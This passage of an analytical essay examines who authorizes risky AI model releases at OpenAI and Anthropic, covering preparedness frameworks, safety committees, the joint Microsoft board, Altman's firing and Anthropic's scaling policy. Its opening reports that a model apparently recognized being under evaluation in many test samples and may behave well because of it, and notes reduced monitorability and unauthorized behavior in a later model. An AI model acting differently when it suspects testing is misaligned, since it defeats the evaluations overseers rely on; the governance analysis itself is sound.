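- **Unreliable tests.** Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction.

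The last two risks affect OpenAI's reason for going ahead. The company acknowledged a substantial decline in monitoring, but wrote that it was confident in releasing Astra because the model respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra behaves well partly because it recognizes tests, this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI checked for this in its simulation by removing the cases in which either model mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports OpenAI's case, but the check would miss cases in which a model noticed the test without mentioning it.

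The system card also comes close to stating a risk tolerance for monitoring. OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well-behaved. It didn't give the limit or name the person who would enforce it.

### Who accepted the risks

The system card records the decision in one sentence, which states that an internal Safeguards Report informed "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for the launch. OpenAI's framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a designee, so the decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he chose, but the sentence doesn't specify which. It suggests that the advisory group agreed, but gives no vote, date, conditions or dissent.

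The other announcements don't name an individual. The notices of 7 and 18 August list their author as "OpenAI", and the announcement of 1 September introduces the finding with "we believe". Press coverage doesn't seem to have named anyone either. The September texts present the safeguards as sufficient, but neither they nor the August notices describe anybody as accepting the remaining risks.

OpenAI may have a fuller record internally, because the framework requires staff to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. A company could publish most of what NASA requires in its signed records without helping attackers. If an assumption about Astra later proves wrong, people outside OpenAI can see which safeguards failed, but they cannot tell who judged them good enough or whether anyone objected.

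### The update that OpenAI expected to make first

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. It apparently did not. On 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical, OpenAI was still writing that it "will evolve our Preparedness Framework" to reflect future models. The system card published with the release two weeks later used version 2's definition of Critical.

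In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document includes sections on determining whether a risk is acceptable and on who is responsible for managing it. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and the new document as an application of parts of it. The new document added to the Preparedness Framework but did not supply the missing standard.

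The delay matters because the rule about halting development, read strictly, required OpenAI to stop developing Astra until it had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new controls and continued some of the work that met them. Its defenders could reply that the controls it announced in August, such as isolated test environments, encryption and constant monitoring, were the specification, and that applying them at once did more for safety than rewriting a policy document. That is a fair point about safety, but it is less convincing about who was in control. OpenAI was writing the standard while it prepared the release that the standard would govern, so nobody could compare Astra's safeguards with requirements settled before the company knew the results.

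### Can the chief executive release anything?

The most sweeping criticism of these rules predates Astra. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) uses affordance analysis, which sorts a text's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or allow something. It found that the framework requests evaluations of a few risks but demands none, and doesn't guarantee the time, money or independence to carry them out. It also found that the framework encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities, and allows the chief executive to unilaterally deploy "even more dangerous capabilities", especially if other developers have done so.

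Parts of this go further than the text supports. Version 2 of the framework no longer has a Medium level, although it is true that models below High need no special safeguards. High models "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment, so a chief executive who released one without safeguards would be breaking OpenAI's own policy.

The criticism is much stronger as a description of who holds power. The chief executive decides what counts as sufficient, and can reject the advisory group's view or proceed without hearing it. Changes to the framework follow the same process, in which the group makes a recommendation and the chief executive makes the final decision. Only the board can overrule the chief executive, whose decisions stand unless it acts. The chief executive is bound by the rule about safeguards but can interpret it generously or amend it.

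The analysis is also partly right about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. This is a version of the marginal risk argument. To lower them, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public announcement is the most useful condition because outsiders can check whether it happened. OpenAI did not invoke the provision in its August and September announcements about Astra.

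When the advisory group assesses any High or Critical model, its considerations include the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without a formal change in the requirements, and so without the public announcement that would accompany one.

A single decision-maker is still defensible. When a committee accepts a risk, each member can blame the others afterwards, and NASA avoids this by making one manager accountable for every acceptance. One person can also act faster in an emergency. But NASA requires its manager to sign, and a specialist's disagreement automatically sends the decision up a level. OpenAI's framework requires no signature and gives its advisory group's objections no automatic route to the board. The main argument for a single decision-maker is that everyone will know whom to hold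 responsible, but with Astra the public does not know whether that person is the chief executive or a designee.

### A resignation over the pace of launches

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned a month after Astra's release. He argued that the company's race from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He sees the problem as a broken culture rather than a missing rule, and discussed that culture in an interview with the American broadcaster NPR (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

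If Robinson is right, a different decision-maker on the same launch schedule might not decide much better. Apollo's three days with Astra fit his account. The August pauses and OpenAI's statement that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to improve the safeguards count against it. Robinson is only one former employee, though he saw a dozen launches up close. His reported criticism doesn't establish that anyone overruled the Safety Advisory Group on Astra or any other model.

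He also objected to OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment, in which the company releases models, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson called this trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows with the models' capability, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The approach works well for many faults, because the company can correct them after users report them, but it works badly for the risks covered by the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tracks a capability under the framework only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so a failure would show that the chief executive had accepted too much risk only when it was too late to reverse the decision.

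## Board and joint committees that can stop an OpenAI release

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, decides which models to release, but two committees have also had power over those decisions. One is the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI set up with Microsoft, its partner and investor. The other is the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

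### A joint review with Microsoft

In a 2023 update on its safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the joint board's processes in 2021, before any law required them. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model is first released or later used in other products. Staff then record in detail how they identified, measured and managed the risks. By the time of the update, the board had reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft also runs its own safety review of each product that uses a model.

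Microsoft's description covers what triggers a review and what the joint board receives, but not what happens if the board's members disagree. Later accounts refer to changes that the board "approved" and to a test that went ahead without its clearance. If the companies needed the board's approval, it had a veto, and they should not have released a model it had not yet considered.

### The GPT-4 test in India

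In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

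On that account, Microsoft was more at fault than OpenAI. But OpenAI's directors had a complaint about Altman, which the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described in a book about the company. According to a summary of her account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he did not tell them that Microsoft had run the test without approval. In the winter of 2022 he also told them the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

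According to Windows Central, OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations in a report on Altman's conduct. The report included the India test, but it isn't clear whether he was disputing the test itself. Microsoft's statement that the joint board reviewed GPT-4 is consistent with both accounts, because the review could have come after the test. The accounts agree on the main point, that the test went ahead without approval, but they may rely on some of the same insiders.

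A test on the public seems to fall within Microsoft's own description of what triggers a review. The joint board's veto failed anyway because Microsoft already had the model and could start using it. Such a veto works only if everyone with access to the model waits for permission.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, was about whether the joint board had to review it. Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early OpenAI investor who now runs a competitor. He claimed that OpenAI had improperly become a for-profit company and abandoned its charitable goals, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

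Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said in recorded testimony under oath that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model could skip the joint board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether she understood this to be true, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the joint board.

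Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that Altman had wrongly cited the legal department in connection with GPT-4 Turbo, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported, and asked an expert witness to assume that this was true. The expert replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, but he had no evidence of his own about the release. Murati testified that the model she was discussing did get its review, which contradicts Molo if they meant the same model.

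Altman's side of this dispute is harder to find. When The Verge asked him more generally why the board had lost trust in him, he said the directors could answer better. Murati now runs a rival company, which gives her a reason to criticize Altman, but she also criticized the directors for firing him. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the review.

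Whatever Altman said, the episode shows a gap in the joint board's authority. Someone has to decide whether a model is new or capable enough to need a review. If the chief executive can settle that question by citing legal advice nobody else has seen, he can bypass the joint board's veto.

### When the board fired the chief executive

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Altman, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The India test was one of the red flags behind the decision, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

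More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. He returned within five days, under a reconstituted board, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of Murati's remarks at a Bloomberg conference. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that Microsoft and other powerful backers also pressed for his return. Murati, who was briefly interim chief executive, said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not come back.

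The directors had the authority to fire Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last because employees could leave together and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article, an outside investigation of the allegations against Altman produced no written report, and the new board was filled with his allies.

Stopping a release is a much smaller step than firing the chief executive. A month's delay would not remove the employees' leader, and directors could justify it with test results, whereas in 2023 they gave staff little explanation for the firing. The 2023 crisis therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI's staff would revolt over one delayed model, but it does suggest that a committee would struggle to hold out if the chief executive treated its objection as a reason to leave.

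### From recommendations to a power to delay

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after the crisis. OpenAI (2024) listed four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical and policy experts as members, so six of the nine founding members worked for OpenAI. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, which meant Altman was helping to advise the board on safety decisions that he would make himself. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes.

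The committee became more independent that September. Altman, OpenAI's board chair Bret Taylor, and the company's experts stepped down from it, according to TIME. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

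OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) changed the committee's powers too, giving it, along with the full board, "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". OpenAI (2025) repeated the commitment the following February. This power resembles a power to reverse, because the release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. In the 2024 update, the company also promised that the committee would approve a new, integrated safety framework. But under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published seven months later, the chief executive makes the final decision on changes to that framework.

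### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The committee's authority gained legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit kept control of the corporation. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so both states' attorneys general reviewed the plan and set conditions before agreeing not to object.

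The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, allows the committee to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's risk thresholds. The committee could therefore stop a launch even if the chief executive had relaxed a threshold to allow it.

Another clause, which may go further, requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It's unclear whether this right is a veto, as an approval right normally would be, because the clause calls it "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the reorganization, when OpenAI had publicly described only a power to delay. The contract should settle whether a release needs the committee's approval.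 OpenAI must send the contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require the company to publish it.

| Body | Power | Kind of power | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Approves models before release | Veto, if the companies needed its approval | The release waits |
| Safety and Security Committee, May 2024 | Advises the full board | Recommendation | The release goes ahead |
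| The same committee, September 2024 | Delays a release until concerns are addressed | Power to delay | The release goes ahead |
| The same committee, October 2025 | Halts a release | Power to reverse | The release goes ahead |
| The same committee, October 2025 | "Effective approval right" | Veto, if the contract requires consent first | The release waits |

The coalition Not For Private Gain had campaigned against OpenAI's reorganization. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the coalition still objected to the outcome but called it a substantial improvement on the original plan. It also interpreted the terms as giving the nonprofit approval rights over safety decisions. The power to halt a release is clearer than those approval rights, but the phrase "halting the release" leaves some doubt about whether the committee could withdraw a model that customers already use.

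### Who can enforce the promises

California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court in San Francisco if it breaks the agreement, for example by ignoring the committee's order to halt a release. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. It must also give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but this requirement alone does not let the attorney general refuse them.

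Delaware's attorney general legally represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, so she represents "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In principle, third parties therefore have a public official who can act for them. They cannot enforce the California agreement themselves, because it is a contract between the state and OpenAI that gives nobody else that right.

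Neither attorney general gained the power to approve a model. They can insist that the committee keep its authority to stop a release, but they can't make it stop one. If the committee reviewed a dangerous model and allowed its release, an attorney general who objected would probably have to show that the directors had breached their legal duties, not just that they had made a mistake.

### What the committee needs to use its power

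The committee can stop a launch only if it knows the launch is coming. According to Fortune (2024), Toner recalled that OpenAI's board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" when the company released it in November 2022. Under the California agreement, the committee's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives all the information its directors regularly get. That helps only if executives tell the company's board in time. The agreement sets no minimum notice period for telling the committee before a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks after first warning of it.

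The committee also needs evidence from people other than those it may overrule. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety tests. The committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams, which reduces the risk that leadership will leave out objections, as managers did before the Challenger launch.

A less noticed clause in the California agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for its own tests of a model before a launch. But this right belongs to the nonprofit, and the agreement doesn't promise the committee any staff or budget of its own. Kolter understands the technology, but he also runs a university department.

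Independence is harder to secure because the nonprofit and the company share most of their directors. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that, at the time of the reorganization, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the campaign against the plan, argued in the same article that the overlap greatly weakens the nonprofit's right to fire the company's directors, since the directors would be firing themselves. In September 2026 the nonprofit added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. That made two of its 11 directors independent, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of the company.

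California and Delaware tried to address this conflict through the directors' duties. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors who sit on both boards also receive annual training on their duties. The rule gives a director who wants to delay a profitable model a good legal answer to impatient investors. It is less useful against a director who puts profit first without admitting it, because the motive would be hard for outsiders to prove.

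Finally, members must be able to use their power without losing their seats. California's agreement protects the committee's authority better than it protects the members. The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit who doesn't sit on the company's board, but the agreement doesn't stop the nonprofit from replacing Kolter as chair with someone else who qualifies. Delaware requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover his replacement. A fixed term, with removal only for stated reasons, would protect a chair who blocked an important launch, but it would also make an incompetent chair harder to replace.

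### Few halts, for reasons that are hard to tell apart

OpenAI has held back at least one finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose delay it announced on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior.

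Beaumont attributed the delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and didn't mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have demanded the delay, agreed to it or only heard about it, so we can't count the episode as a use of its power. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the delay but called for a way to find out how such decisions are made.

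The joint board comes closest to a documented refusal. If Hagey's account is right, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. It may have rejected the other two or not finished reviewing them. OpenAI's 2024 announcement describes the Safety and Security Committee's review of the o1 model, which the company then released, but does not describe the committee halting a release.

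A committee that never stops a release is not necessarily weak, because executives may expect its objections and fix problems before asking for approval. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The nonprofit's board did try once, when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, and the failure of that attempt supports Weissman's view better than the lack of other attempts does.

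Two companies could each release 20 models without a halt. Managers at one might have postponed three launches because they expected the committee to refuse, while the other's committee spent ten minutes on each model and approved them all. Both committees would have the same public record, which also wouldn't show a private warning that led to a delay. To tell the committees apart, outsiders would need to know when each received the test results, what it asked for, and whether the company changed its plans afterwards.

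Murati sent a model to the joint board even though, according to her testimony, chief executive Sam Altman had told her she didn't need to. The review requirement affected her decision without the board having to block anything, but it worked because she doubted what Altman had told her and checked.

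## Anthropic: two officers decide, with board approval in one case

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, two officers make the decision that OpenAI's chief executive makes alone. Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), assigns "the ultimate determination" to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Their approval is enough unless a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that elects most of the directors, must also approve.

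Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause without required safeguards; introduces Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; confirms that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
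| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the trust powers over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons; changes the rules for analyses between reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the automated research threshold again; lets fewer staff see the full report |

### How a Risk Report gets approved

A Risk Report is a public document on the dangers of Anthropic's models and the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. It must assess the residual risk, both for each threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy sets out four steps:

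1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Staff comment on weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with the comments, and decide whether to approve it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust.

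The second step has become looser. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required the comments to come from "separate internal reviewers". Version 3.4 requires only "comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from people close to the drafting.

The fourth step is a strength because directors and trustees see the staff's criticisms as well as the executives' conclusion, whereas the most senior officials never heard the engineers' objections before the Challenger launch. But the criticisms reach Anthropic's board only after the two officers have decided. Any outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their views may arrive even later. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish outside reviews before the board sees the report.

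Anthropic must also give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. An employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can report this anonymously, and the company promises to investigate and prevent retaliation. This channel is less useful to someone who thinks the officers followed every step and still accepted too much risk, since that isn't a breach.

### If the two officers disagree

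The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The most natural reading is that both must approve, which would give each a veto. The officer's listed duties support this reading, because they include approving relevant decisions on development and deployment.

However, the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, who can remove them or whom they report to. If the chief executive can replace the officer, they can get around a veto by doing so. NASA avoids this problem by sending disagreements between a manager and a technical authority up one level. Anthropic could do the same by adding a sentence to the policy that refers any disagreement between the two officers to the board.

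The officer also proposes changes to the policy, makes "judgment calls" on what it means, oversees how staff carry it out and approves the decisions it governs. These powers could check one another if different people held them. The main limit is that the board must approve any amendment after consulting the trust, so neither officer could raise a threshold just before a release without the directors' agreement. At OpenAI, the chief executive has the final say on such changes.

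### When the board and the trust must approve

If a marginal risk argument plays "a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can block the two officers' decision.

Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model would substantially help people who want to build a biological weapon. If the officers argued that releasing it would change little because a rival already sells a model that is just as helpful, they would need both bodies' approval. If they instead concluded that the safeguards made the risk low, and mentioned the rival only as a supporting point, they could decide on their own.

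If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies its decision "partly" by marginal risk, the report must compare competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund say that board and trust approval applies whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but the policy requires that approval only when marginal risk plays a "major role".

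The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, including what counts as major, and so has a large say in when the exception to their own authority applies. The requirement also gives the officers a reason to avoid the argument by rating the model's own risk as low. Directors and trustees could challenge that rating when they receive the report, but by then the officers have approved it.

The board also includes executives. Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board. The policy doesn't require either of them to abstain from voting on a report he has approved. The trust's separate consent is therefore the more independent of the two checks.

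### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a trust under Delaware law with five trustees. It exists to serve a purpose, whereas most trusts hold property for particular people. The trust could at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, with the number rising in stages to three. When it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the trustees hold no shares in the company.

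Bernanke's fellow trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in October, when *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg (2026)) described the group. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trustees' careers support his view, since they have run or advised large institutions but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may therefore struggle to challenge a 186-page technical report without help.

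Version 3.2 of the policy lets the trust require a public or private outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic now needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it chooses, where previously it only had to consult the trust. It must also brief the trustees regularly on training, tests, safeguards and risks.

Without such a request, an outside review is required only if a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and is heavily redacted. The trust's new power therefore matters most for models that Anthropic places below that threshold, which so far include every model it has released.

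None of these powers lets the trust stop an ordinary release. The trustees could remove directors, whose replacements could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but that would take time and be a drastic response to one disputed model. The trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain important board actions, but that may not help with a release, which the two officers can approve without a board decision.

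### What the share offering changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust still generally elects and removes a majority of the directors through a special class of stock. This right, the trust's main power, has no expiry date. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

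The offering gave Anthropic's seven co-founders, including the Amodeis, joint control of a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. They use it to elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Outside investors share the remaining votes, so a fund that wanted faster releases could not outvote the founders. The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the arrangement.

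The offering also seems to have changed who can override the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to an academic paper, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule it if the employees, who receive their own class of voting stock, sided with them. Founders and employees may care more about Anthropic's mission than outside investors do, but they include the people whose decisions the trust is supposed to check.

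The trust's role in approving Risk Reports comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the offering did not change it. That role is easier to remove than the trust's board seats, because the policy is voluntary and the board must consult the trust before amending it but doesn't need its consent. In principle, the board could remove the trust's veto over marginal risk arguments, although the trust could then replace the directors who voted to do so.

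### What authorizes a release between reports

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but it releases models more often than that. The first report came out in February 2026 and the latest, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in August. In the three months after the August report, the company released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, then Opus 5.5, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

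Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of any new public model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The analysis can appear in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. If an internal model is sufficiently risky, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognizing the danger. In April 2026, it published the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, instead of waiting for the next full report.

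These analyses inform the public, but they don't authorize anything. The policy's steps for review, approval by both officers and notice to the board apply to Risk Reports, and it has no equivalent steps for a system card. Two other provisions fill part of the gap:

- When the officers approve a Risk Report, they also decide on "any downstream deployment or development plans", which could include a model due for release a month later.
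- The Responsible Scaling Officer has a standing duty to approve relevant deployment decisions, based on Anthropic's risk assessments.

For a model that Anthropic had not yet planned when the last report came out, the officer's approval is the only one the policy clearly requires. In practice, Amodei presumably approves major releases too, as any chief executive would.

The gap also affects the marginal risk exception, which requires the board and the trust to approve "the Risk Report". If Anthropic relied on a marginal risk argument for a release between reports, there would be no new report for them to approve. The rule's purpose suggests that they should still have a vote, but its wording doesn't guarantee one.

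Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, shows how one report can support later releases. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August report describes the company's models as of 15 July. The safety argument for Opus 5.5 at its release was therefore mainly about models from more than two months earlier, updated with tests on the new model.

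### The release of Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced two versions of one model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos 5.2 has weaker restrictions, and organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for it. Anthropic therefore had to decide who could use the less restricted version as well as whether to release the model.

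According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the system card updates an earlier assessment of misalignment risk. The latest full assessment, the August Risk Report, rated that risk as low.

The report argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe undetected misalignment was "very unlikely". If a model did have such misalignment throughout, the report considered it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The low rating depends more on the belief that such models are rare than on confidence that Anthropic could contain one.

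METR (2026), an outside organization, also tested the model and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. These observations date from 23 September, about seven weeks before the release. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR's own later assessment of AI research at Anthropic drew on much more internal information.

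Anthropic's public reason for giving everyone access to Fable 5.2 was that its safeguards allowed the company to "make it available to all users". The announcement also described benefits, such as software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible and progress on open problems in physics. The policy requires Anthropic to explain whether benefits justify the risks only in a Risk Report, so the company can wait until the next one, due by February 2027, to weigh them explicitly for Mythos 5.2.

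The policy implies that the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the release, along with Amodei if the two had included the model in the plans they approved in August. It doesn't require Anthropic to publish the approval, its date or any conditions. Outsiders can learn a good deal about Anthropic's reasons for the release, but they have to infer from the rules who accepted the risk.

### No known use of the exception

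There is no public sign that the board and the trust have ever had to approve a Risk Report because of a marginal risk argument. The published ratings also suggest that they haven't. Anthropic described the risk from misalignment as low in both August and September, so it had no need to argue that its competitors were just as dangerous.

If Anthropic used the exception, outsiders should be able to tell, because a report that relied on marginal risk would have to include the comparison with competitors, unless Anthropic redacted it. The trust's only veto over deployment therefore appears to be untested. Nobody outside the company knows how long the trustees would take to vote or what evidence they would ask for.

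### Why Anthropic gave up the fixed rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Until February 2026, when a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to have the matching safeguards in place or pause.

Williams and Freund explain that a footnote to the old rule let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The commitment was always conditional, although many readers took it to be firm and Anthropic did not correct them.

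Version 3 keeps some unconditional promises, such as maintaining existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons, but turns most of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all its close competitors can show their own models are safe. If several companies are racing and some are careless, which is more likely, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment.

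Anthropic's main reason was that the total danger depends on every developer. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, made the case in more detail. Williams and Freund report that he pointed to how much effort the existing protections had taken and argued that the highest level of security against theft isn't currently achievable. They also write that the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive upgrade or a pause.

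Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favorably, reasoning that Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway and that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would break or avoid through a footnote. They valued the new reports, especially for covering internal models, but objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggested requiring the board to sign off on any model above a certain capability, which version 3.4 still doesn't do.

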